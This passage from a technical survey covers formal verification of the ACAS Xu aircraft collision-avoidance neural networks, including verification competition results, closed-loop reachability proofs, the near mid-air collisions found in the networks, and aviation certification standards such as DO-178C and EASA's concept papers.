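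Each check in the ACAS Xu set has a limit of 116 seconds, so that all 186 fit into six hours. The table shows how many checks each tool solved, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers count a missing or invalid counterexample as a wrong answer.

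| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | – | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183, and 1 wrong |
| Bright | – | 179 |
| ACT | – | 178, and 3 wrong |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |
| SobolBox | 161, and 1 wrong | 157 |
| n2v | – | 118 |
| SuperSimple | – | 92 |
| Agate | – | 85, and 46 wrong |

Reluplex took 50.1 hours to prove property 6 on one network. A tool that needs the full 116 seconds is still about 1,500 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor, but nnenum solved all 186 checks in 2025 without one. Tools have also solved the five checks on which Reluplex ran out of time, including the one for property 7, which covers a network's whole input range.

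Vibecheck is a new verification tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second overall in the 2026 competition and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

ACAS Xu is still part of that track, which includes a benchmark if at least half of the participants vote for it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits the problem. Its developer entered it partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of 150 checks on a set of malware detectors but only half of the ACAS Xu checks, so the other half still seem to need a more elaborate method. ACAS Xu can expose a weak or faulty new tool, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones. On a harder set of image classifiers, the best tool in 2026 solved 38 of 60 checks.

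### What a full score measures

A full score consists of 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Most of the counterexamples do not point to a fault that anyone wants to fix. At least 35 concern property 2, where Katz and colleagues judged the failures acceptable. Six more come from applying properties 3 and 4 to the three networks that they had left out when testing those properties. In another, for property 8, the network did give a wrong advisory. Researchers keep that network in the set so that new results stay comparable with old ones.

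The networks are also tiny, with about 13,000 parameters each, compared with 138 million for the largest image network in the competition. A method that relies on a network having few inputs or few units may fail on larger ones. In 2025, nnenum solved every ACAS Xu check but only 23 of 180 checks on a set of image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN solved 153.

Faster proofs do not make the networks better copies of ACAS Xu. The networks were trained on an early prototype of the tables, and those that Boniol and colleagues tested often gave different turn advisories from a later version. Even a complete set of proofs covers only individual advisories, not the flight path that results from them.

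Because the checks never change, developers can also tune their tools to them. The rules let each team choose its own settings, and the NNV team adapts its method to each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce tuning in future competitions. However, NeuralSAT solved all 186 checks in 2025, and its developers report that it needs no tuning.

One way to make old checks harder is to rewrite the network without changing its outputs. A program called Relusplitter does this by replacing units that are always on or always off with units that can switch. For example, a unit that is always on and outputs *z* gives the same result as

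max(0, *z* − 1) − max(0, 1 − *z*) + 1

but the two new units switch at *z* = 1. Relusplitter starts from ACAS Xu networks and several image networks. The best tool solved 78% of its checks in 2025, and two tools solved all 120 checks in the 2026 set.

### New questions about the same networks

The 2026 competition also had two new ACAS Xu sets of 50 checks each, named "isomorphic" and "monotonic". They use a new file format in which a property can refer to several networks, or to several runs of the same network. The names suggest that the first set compares the outputs of two networks, and that the second checks whether an output only rises, or only falls, as an input increases. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 isomorphic checks, and the next best tool solved 40. All 50 monotonic properties are false, so that set tests whether tools can find counterexamples but not whether they can prove a property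 true.

Other researchers ask how likely a violation is. Sensor errors often follow a bell curve, which has no strict limits, so a property may fail for a few extreme inputs and hold for nearly all others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for the probability that the output is safe. Their program works as follows:

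1. It takes the unresolved box of inputs with the highest probability, starting with one box that covers practically all inputs.
2. It samples points in the box and cuts the box into smaller ones, roughly along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.
3. It uses linear bounds to label each smaller box as safe, unsafe or unresolved.
4. It repeats these steps until the unresolved boxes have a total probability below a chosen limit.

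The probability that an input falls in a safe box is the lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and the probability that it falls outside every unsafe box is the upper limit. In the two-unit network, suppose *x* is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an output above 1 is unsafe. If the program has shown that all inputs between −0.9 and 0.9 are safe and all inputs beyond ±1.1 are unsafe, the probability of a safe output is between 92.8% and 97.2%, and the true value is 95.4%.

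Li and colleagues tested the method on networks including ACAS Xu and a rocket lander controller, and report that it was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. The method's result depends on the assumed distribution of errors. For ACAS Xu, the result would also apply to only one advisory at a time, but errors in successive sensor readings may be related.

### Rounding and wrong answers

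Most verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. When two advisories have almost equal scores, a much smaller rounding difference can change which one scores best.

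In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a tolerance of a millionth. On one set of image classifiers, NNV came first with 190 proofs under the strict rule, but under the tolerant rule 19 of them counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

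A tolerance can also make a true property false, because it admits inputs slightly outside the region. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers recalculate the output with fixed software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrides any claimed proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but claimed proofs are not overridden. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the fixed software also rounds. Rounding would also be a problem in an aircraft, where a proof about exact numbers may not cover the onboard computer's rounded calculations. PyRAT is one of the few tools that account for rounding, when it runs on an ordinary processor.

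Verification tools can also make errors for reasons other than rounding in the network. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou could produce false proofs for one type of image network. Marabou had passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which reported that no solution existed even though the researchers expected counterexamples.

To catch such errors, the competition includes sets with known answers. One set consists of 3-SAT problems encoded as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that the general problem is hard. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. All 50 properties in the 2025 version of that set were false, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA reported 18.

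When the correct answers are not known, a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks on a set of image networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The set's designers had removed nearly all checks with known counterexamples, so other tools had little chance of contradicting ACT. ACT, which gave ten wrong answers on other sets, received full marks on this one, but the scoring cannot show whether its 77 additional proofs are correct.

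### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network once. For ReLU networks, a tool can support a claim that no counterexample exists by listing cases and giving a short contradiction for each.

The proof that the output of the two-unit network never reaches 1.5 has this form, with two cases that each lead to the contradiction 1 ≥ 1.5. For a larger network, the tool outputs how many times to add each inequality to reach such a contradiction. A separate checker then verifies the sums and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding, and it can be much shorter than the tool, so it is easier to inspect. But a tool that splits a problem into a million cases may need a million contradictions.

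The competition does not yet require such proofs, and the 2025 and 2026 reports describe them as a longer-term goal. For now, the best evidence that the 139 ACAS Xu proofs are correct is that three tools from different teams reached the same totals in 2026 and no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

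## Whether aircraft steered by the networks still collide

Each ACAS Xu check in the annual competition covers a single evaluation of a network, but an encounter can last more than a minute, with a new advisory every second. To find out whether the networks prevent collisions, researchers have to analyse the advisories together with the motion of both aircraft.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

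Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. A network that advises strong left one second and strong right the next satisfies the property that it must not advise "clear of conflict" (COC). But the turns cancel out, and the ownship flies almost straight into the intruder.

Open-loop verification, the kind used in the competition, cannot detect this. Closed-loop verification follows the whole cycle. The positions and speeds of the aircraft determine the network's inputs, the network's scores determine the advisory, the ownship turns as advised for one second, and the new positions and speeds determine the next inputs.

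A proof has to cover every way an encounter can begin, so the program follows sets of states instead of single flights. In forward reachability, which Irfan and colleagues also used for small drones, the program starts with all possible initial states and computes which states the aircraft can reach after one second, two seconds and so on. If none of these states is an NMAC, the system is safe under the assumptions of the model.

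An invented rule for climbing and descending shows how this works. The intruder flies level. The ownship climbs if it is at or above the intruder's height and descends if it is below, changing the height difference by 60 ft each second. The aircraft are too close if they are within 100 ft vertically. By symmetry, it is enough to consider an ownship above the intruder.

Suppose the program divides the height difference into cells of 100 ft. An ownship in the lowest cell, 0 to 100 ft, is between 60 and 160 ft above the intruder a second later. This range overlaps both the lowest cell and the next one up. The program records only which cells are reachable, so it has to allow for the ownship being anywhere in the lowest cell again, and the same thing happens every second. The program can therefore never prove that the ownship leaves the lowest cell, although it always does within two seconds.

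The proof succeeds with cells of 50 ft. An ownship in the 0–50 ft cell moves to between 60 and 110 ft, and one in the 50–100 ft cell moves to between 110 and 160 ft. After two seconds, no cell below 100 ft is reachable. So a failed proof may mean only that the cells are too large.

### HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer applied this method to two open-source systems they had built for research, because some ACAS X systems were unfinished and not public. VerticalCAS issues climb and descend advisories and resembles early versions of ACAS Xa. HorizontalCAS issues turn advisories and resembles early versions of ACAS Xu. Later studies, such as Christensen and colleagues' work on safety nets, call them VCAS and HCAS.

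| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 9 | 5 |
| States in the table | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |
| Size of the table | 1.22 GB | 40.6 MB |
| Number of networks | 9 | 40 |
| Hidden units per network | 125 | 125 |
| Size of the networks | 103 kB | 442 kB |
| States with the same advisory as the table | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Cells in the analysis | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Processor time to find the advisories in every cell | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |

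Both systems are simpler than ACAS Xu. In the VerticalCAS analysis, the intruder always flies level. In HorizontalCAS, the ownship always flies at 200 ft per second (118 knots) and the intruder at 185 ft per second (110 knots).

For each cell, the tool ReluVal finds the advisories that the network might give somewhere in the cell. The analysis assumes that any of them could occur at any point in the cell. It then calculates where the aircraft could be one second later and marks every cell that this region touches. At each step it also adds the cells at the edge of the system's range, because a new intruder can appear there at any time.

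The program stops when the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set contains no NMAC at that point, none can occur later, so the proof holds for any length of time. The set for VerticalCAS stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft could first lose horizontal separation, and the set for HorizontalCAS did so 115 seconds after they could first lose vertical separation.

### How much error the proofs allow

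A proof has to rule out an NMAC for every pilot response in the model, however unlikely, while dynamic programming can give unlikely responses little weight. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used a narrower pilot model for the proofs than for the tables. In VerticalCAS, the pilot follows each climb or descend advisory at exactly the average acceleration in the original model. When the advisory is COC, the pilot may accelerate by up to 3 ft/s² in either direction.

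The researchers then widened all these limits by the same margin until the proof failed:

| Margin on acceleration | Guaranteed vertical separation | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | proved |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | proved |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | proved |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | proved |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | not proved |

The table gives the separation at the moment when the aircraft could first lose horizontal separation. With a margin of 5 ft/s², a pilot who receives a first climb advisory may accelerate upwards at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s².

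A three-second delay in the pilot's response was a bigger problem. If the intruder is just above the ownship, the system may advise a descent while the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship then climbs past the intruder, and the system advises a climb just as the pilot begins the descent. The analysis found many such paths to an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer added an online cost that prevents a second reversal, and then proved VerticalCAS safe despite the delay.

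HorizontalCAS was proved to keep the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart if the intruder flew straight and the ownship turned at exactly the assumed rates. The proof failed when the researchers relaxed these conditions even slightly. They then computed a new table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. These networks alert more often, and their proof allows each aircraft's turn rate to differ from the assumed rate by up to 0.2° per second. All the HorizontalCAS proofs assume strong turns of 3.5° per second, although the model used to compute the table has an average of 3°.

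Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe in two other cases. In the first, both aircraft flew at the same speed, and the proof failed because the overestimated cells let the intruder come closer than it really could. The second allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. ReluVal then took about a hundred times as long, and many cells allowed both strong left and strong right whatever the previous advisory was, so the analysis could not rule out an endless series of reversals. Neither failure shows that a real NMAC is possible.

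They also tested how late the system can start to act, for example because it is busy avoiding another aircraft. The proof succeeded if the system ignored an intruder straight ahead until the intruder was about 11,600 ft away, but not if it ignored the intruder until about 10,000 ft. Two aircraft flying head-on at these speeds cover the difference in about four seconds.

### Proofs for some of the ACAS Xu networks

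*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the ones for aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft per second (415 knots) and the intruder at 600 (355 knots). The intruder appears 8,000 ft away in any direction and flies straight.

They criticised Julian and Kochenderfer for checking the aircraft's positions only once a second, since an intruder could enter and leave the 500 ft circle between two checks. Their program encloses the whole path in boxes, ten for each second of flight. It also applies each advisory one second after the measurement, to allow for computing time.

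The researchers divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. If the program could not prove a box safe, it cut the box into eight and tried again, at most twice. After about 12 days, it had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was lowest, at around 75%, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right.

The remaining 9.7% are unresolved, and in some of them an NMAC is unavoidable. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft meet about six seconds after the intruder appears. The ownship flies straight for the first second. Even if it turns strongly after that, simple geometry gives a closest distance of about 485 ft, so no advisory could prevent the NMAC.

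Other researchers used star sets, which can track the aircraft as well as the values inside a network. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) applies star sets to selected encounters, using the tools NNV and nnenum. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues continued the work in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. But Sheikhi and Bak point out in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) that this work allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around specific test cases.

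Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight closed-loop tests for future tools. The easiest vary one or two quantities, such as the intruder's heading, and the hardest varies the intruder's position, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft at once. They thought the tools of 2023 could not produce a full proof for the hardest test.

### A proof without a time limit

A property of a single evaluation can guarantee safety if researchers derive it from the way the vehicle moves. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, explain this with a car that approaches another car from behind. If the distance is *p*, the closing speed is *v* and the strongest braking is *B*, the driver can still avoid a crash as long as

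*p* ≥ *v*² / (2*B*)

At a closing speed of 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. The states in which the car has enough distance to stop form a safe envelope. If every decision made inside the envelope keeps the car inside it until the next decision, a car that starts inside the envelope never crashes. Proving that a network is safe then only requires checking one decision at a time.

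For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for vertical manoeuvres. Its boundary is curved, like the one for the car, but most verification tools accept only straight-line limits, so Teuber and colleagues' program first approximates the curves with straight lines. When the verification tool finds a region with possible counterexamples, the program checks that region against the exact curves.

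VerticalCAS networks for eight previous advisories were tested against an intruder in level flight. Only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. For each of the other six, whose previous advisory was a climb or descent, the program listed every region that contained counterexamples in less than six hours. It found between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions per network. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network reversed it to a descent at the same rate, which led to an avoidable NMAC six seconds later.

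A less complete search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks too. The analysis left out COC advisories, so its positive results do not cover cases where a network fails to alert.

These results do not contradict the earlier proof for VerticalCAS. The networks Teuber and colleagues describe are larger, with 270 hidden units instead of 125. Their analysis also starts from every state in the envelope, including states that the network's advisories might never lead to. Julian and Kochenderfer started with the aircraft far apart and followed only the states that could result.

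*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* identifies the critical states in which the choice of action determines whether the aircraft stays safe, and checks every decision the network makes in those states.

### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the full set of 45 networks safe at every speed they were trained for. They made assumptions that favour the system:

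- the sensors are perfect
- the ownship follows each advisory immediately and turns at exactly the right rate
- the intruder flies straight
- both aircraft keep a constant speed
- every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the networks' range

Real flights are harder than this, so better sensors or faster pilots would not fix a system that fails under these conditions.

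Bak and Tran used backward reachability, which starts from the NMACs and works back in time. The invented climbing rule shows why this can be quick. Suppose the ownship is between 0 and 100 ft above the intruder and has been climbing at 60 ft per second. A second ago, it was between 60 ft below and 40 ft above. The rule advises a climb only at or above the intruder's height, so it must have been 0 to 40 ft above. A second before that, it would have been 20 to 60 ft below the intruder, where the rule advises a descent. No earlier state fits, so an ownship that has followed the rule for two seconds cannot be this close.

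For ACAS Xu, the program covers all possible NMACs, including every combination of speeds, headings and previous advisories, with about 1.27 million small sets of states. For each set, the program reverses one second of motion and keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the required advisory. It repeats this until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart. If they get that far apart, the program has found a path from a normal start to an NMAC.

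Bak and Tran rounded the state before each evaluation to avoid analysing a network over a continuous set of inputs. They first used steps of 500 ft in position, 100 ft per second in speed and 1.5° in heading. All states in the same grid box get the same advisory, so a single evaluation covers the whole box. The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or type.

A path to an NMAC might exist only in the rounded system, so the researchers replay each path with the original networks and exact inputs. If the NMAC disappears, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually either shows that a rounded system is safe or finds an NMAC with the original networks.

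The first search usually took less than a minute to find an NMAC, and the replay confirmed that the original networks had the same problem.

### Four near mid-air collisions

Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail. The table below includes how far apart the aircraft would have passed if neither had turned, calculated from the published starting positions and speeds. For the last encounter, which starts with the aircraft at different altitudes, both distances are for the moment when vertical separation ends.

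| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance without turns | Distance with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 490 ft | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
| Jump in the bearing | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 75 ft | 471 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 56,000 ft | 498.5 ft |

In one encounter, the intruder approaches from ahead on the left at about 660 knots, while the ownship flies at 83 knots. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is in range. The ownship turns right for most of the next minute, but an NMAC still occurs. Bak and Tran attribute the NMAC to the ownship's low speed and suggest a longer range, so that the turn can begin earlier. They also suggest a separate "do not turn" advisory, because COC leaves the pilot free to turn.

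In the **tail chase**, the intruder comes from behind on the left. It would have crossed well behind the ownship and passed on the right, more than 4,000 ft away. When the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the network starts turning the ownship right and continues until the ownship has turned almost 90° and is back in the intruder's path. The result is an induced NMAC, which a system can cause even if its risk ratio is good.

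**Jump in the bearing.** The speeds are the most ordinary of the four, 66 knots for the ownship and 231 for the intruder. The aircraft are on a collision course, and the network advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds. By then the intruder is almost exactly behind the ownship, about 4,900 ft away. Its bearing passes from −179° to 179°, an actual change of only 2° but a jump across almost the whole input range of the network. In that second, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the new turn takes the ownship back towards the intruder's path. If the ownship had continued the weak left turn, the aircraft would have passed about 700 ft apart. Bak and Tran think the jump in the input is the likely cause.

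In the fast-ownship case, the aircraft start at different altitudes and will lose vertical separation in 75 seconds. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds and be far apart by the time their altitudes matched. Instead, the networks turn the ownship right for 70 seconds, until it is flying close beside the intruder in much the same direction. This NMAC is also induced, although the final distance is only 1.5 ft inside the limit. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have avoided it by ending the right turn a few seconds earlier.

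### Where the rounded system is safe

Because many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second. Using a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in that range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft per second, where they found the encounter with the fast ownship.

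The safe range is about 590 to 710 knots, while the drones in Stroeve and colleagues' simulations of ACAS Xu flew at 120 to 140 knots.

Bak and Tran also tested the networks in a narrower case that is closer to how drones fly, using the two fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, 118 and 110 knots. They proved the rounded system safe at these speeds. The proof took 61 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most about two hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer had needed 227 hours of processor time to analyse the smaller HorizontalCAS networks at the same speeds.

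In both proofs, Bak and Tran check for an NMAC only once a second, which is the weakness that Clavière and colleagues criticised. When two aircraft approach head-on at 1,200 ft per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 ft between checks. That is more than twice the width of the circle of 500 ft radius, so the proof for fast aircraft could miss an NMAC. Bak and Tran note that they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. The four counterexamples are still valid because each contains an NMAC at one of the checked times.

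The proofs also apply only to a system that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the real system, which would then behave like a large lookup table. Bak and Tran expect this would usually make the advisories slightly worse but the system much easier to analyse.

### How often random simulation finds the failures

Bak and Tran also looked for NMACs by simulating random encounters under the same ideal conditions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches in which the vertical separation was shrinking.

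| | Same altitude | Shrinking vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In the NMACs at the same altitude, the ownship averaged 133 ft per second and the intruder 998. One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the figures are clear. NMACs are much rarer when the vertical separation is shrinking, because the aircraft have to be close horizontally at the moment they reach the same altitude. A batch of 1.5 million such encounters would usually contain no NMAC.

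Bak and Tran gave every speed and direction the same probability, so these rates do not apply to real traffic, but they show that the networks prevent most collisions under ideal conditions. If neither aircraft turned, the two would pass within 500 ft of each other in roughly 3,900 of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude. With the networks, the simulation recorded about 17 NMACs, although checking once a second would miss some in either case.

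The results are worse if the intruder turns. In Sheikhi and Bak's hardest test, 8 in a million encounters ended in an NMAC when the intruder flew straight. When it turned at a constant rate throughout, the figure was between 411 and 599, depending on the turn. (The caption gives the rates per million, but the column headings give them in per cent, which is the only reading that fits the number of simulations.)

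### Network, table, range or physics

Some collisions are unavoidable, whatever collision avoidance system the ownship uses. A faster intruder that keeps steering towards the ownship will catch it. In the head-on encounter at 8,000 ft, the ownship has too little time to turn away.

The ownship was physically able to avoid the NMAC in all four encounters that Bak and Tran describe. Two of the NMACs would not have happened without the networks, and in the encounter with the jump in the bearing, the ownship only had to continue its turn. In the encounter with the turn at the edge of the range, the aircraft would have passed more than 3,000 ft apart if the ownship had instead made a strong turn to either side when it began that turn, and held it. A longer range might help, but the networks already had enough time to avoid this NMAC.

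The fault may be in the networks or in the table they copy, and Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with the table to check. The jump in the bearing between −180° and 180° suggests that the network is at fault. Both values are the same direction, so a correctly computed table should have the same scores for both, but a network can score them differently because they are at opposite ends of its input range. However, the table might also switch its advice from left to right when an intruder crosses behind the ownship.

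Tables can be unsafe too. According to Teuber and colleagues, Jeannin and colleagues showed that the original ACAS X proposal, which used a table, was unsafe. Dynamic programming weighs collisions against alerts, so even a correctly computed table may leave a small risk of an NMAC.

The closed-loop studies of the 45 networks also leave out parts of the complete system. Bak and Tran used only the networks' scores, without the penalty and online costs in the 2018 design. A similar online cost was enough to make VerticalCAS safe with a slow pilot, so including the online costs might prevent some of these NMACs. The studies also omit climb and descend advisories, which would help most when the aircraft are at the same altitude.

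The networks copy an early prototype, so the counterexamples are not evidence that the later logic in the 2020 standard has the same faults. Bak and Tran published the starting positions and speeds for the four encounters, so anyone with the prototype table and the standard's tables could replay the encounters with each.

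## What aviation authorities require before a network can replace the table

Bak and Tran found near mid-air collisions with the prototype networks even under ideal conditions, which would rule those networks out. A manufacturer that wanted to replace the ACAS Xu table with better networks would have to convince the FAA or EASA that the networks give the right advisory in every situation the aircraft may meet, and that the onboard computer runs them correctly. It would also have to repeat much of this work after each update. The existing rules for avionics software cover the program that runs a network but give little guidance on the network's learned parameters.

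### How DO-178C builds confidence in software

DO-178C, the general standard for aviation software, sets objectives for how engineers write and check a program, but it does not require a proof that the program is correct. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for failures that could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level B covers hazardous failures, and level C covers major ones and has 62 objectives. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

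Many of the objectives concern traceability. For example, one requirement for the program that reads the ACAS Xu table might be to issue no advisory if the intruder is further away than the largest distance in the table. Engineers turn this into a more detailed requirement, then into a few lines of code, and write tests for it. They record the links in both directions, so that every requirement can be traced to code and every line of code to a requirement. Reviewers then check each step against the one before.

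Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never reach a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

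These methods suit a program that reads a table. The program finds the neighbouring grid points, fetches their costs, adds the online costs and picks the advisory with the lowest total. A person can say what each step is for and check that the code does it.

### How engineers check the table itself

Structural coverage doesn't show whether the table's entries are correct, because a few lookups can run all of the code and leave nearly all of the 2.2 billion numbers unread. DO-178C treats such numbers as a "parameter data item", a separate file that influences what the software does. Engineers have to show that the file is correct and complete.

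For ACAS Xu, simulations, flight tests and committee reviews assess whether the numbers in the table give good advice. These happen once for all manufacturers, before the standard is issued. Each manufacturer is then responsible for checking that the file on the aircraft matches the approved table, which it can do byte by byte.

In their overview of collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues call the move from written rules to an optimised table a significant step in getting complex decision-making systems accepted. They expect neural networks to need new regulatory processes.

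### Why the same evidence says little about trained weights

A program that runs a ReLU network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. In almost every evaluation, some units are on and others are off, so a single test can execute every statement and both outcomes of the on/off decision. That test gives full coverage at level B but exercises only one of the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns in an ACAS Xu network.

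Traceability and review fail for a different reason. If one of a network's 13,305 parameters is −0.031, nobody can trace that value to a requirement that rules out −0.032, and no reviewer can tell which is better. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee that is writing a standard for machine learning, calls this a gap in the current approach. Conventional standards assume that people design software for other people to understand, whereas a training program produces a low-level design that nobody can trace directly to a function.

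A manufacturer could store the weights in a parameter data file and confirm that the aircraft has the right file, but no approved set of weights exists to compare it with. If RTCA and EUROCAE published networks with the standard, each manufacturer's task would be much the same as with the table. The committees would then have to show that the networks are good enough, which would be no easier for them than for a manufacturer.

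### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA has addressed this gap in a series of concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers level 1 systems, which assist a person, and level 2 systems, which act automatically under human oversight. ACAS Xu seems to belong to level 1 if it only advises a remote pilot, and to level 2 or above if it turns the drone by itself.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through the tests. EASA's version adds steps for data and training in the middle, which makes a W. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), conventional assurance still applies to the whole system, and the new steps apply to the learned part.

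Christensen and colleagues followed the process for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified research systems:

1. They took over an existing description of how pilots would use the system. It assumes European airspace in which every aircraft has ADS-B, and a pilot who checks that an advisory is safe before following it.
2. They set the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work, as a range for each input.
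3. They required the system to give the table's advisory at every grid point.
4. They prepared the data from the table, trained the networks and compared the results with the table.
5. They checked the finished system, including the corrections for the networks' errors.

Even a perfect result for HorizontalCAS would leave most of the conditions the real ACAS Xu system covers untested. HorizontalCAS has fixed speeds and a range of 56,000 ft, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots and intruders about 85,000 ft away.

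Issue 02 gives each objective a code, with LM for the learning process and IMP for the implementation. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | state measurable limits on the model's error for new inputs |
| LM-09 | measure performance on test data |
| LM-10 | verify the trained model against its requirements |
| LM-12 | show that the model is stable throughout the domain |
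| LM-13 | show that it is robust in adverse conditions |
| LM-16 | confirm that the verification is complete |
| IMP-11 | verify the implemented model against its requirements |

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. It also renumbers the objectives. In September, EASA still called it a proposed issue.

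EASA has also started to write formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

### The industry standard and the FAA's roadmap

The industry standard ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324, is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to provide what EASA asks for in its concept papers. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on the subject since 2019.

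The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's official page for the WG-114 working group still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. The ACAS Xu networks meet this condition, because each training example is a state labelled with the table's scores. The limit on risk is a bigger problem, because manufacturers will not be able to use the first edition for any component above level C. Christensen and colleagues write that an incorrect ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic consequences, which suggests a higher level. A manufacturer might argue that the network needs only level C because other parts of the system would limit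 the effects of its errors. The manufacturer would then need a component that detects wrong advisories independently of the network.

Researchers have shown how some learned systems, such as one that classifies runway signs, could satisfy conventional processes up to level C. Christensen and colleagues conclude that more critical systems need dedicated methods.

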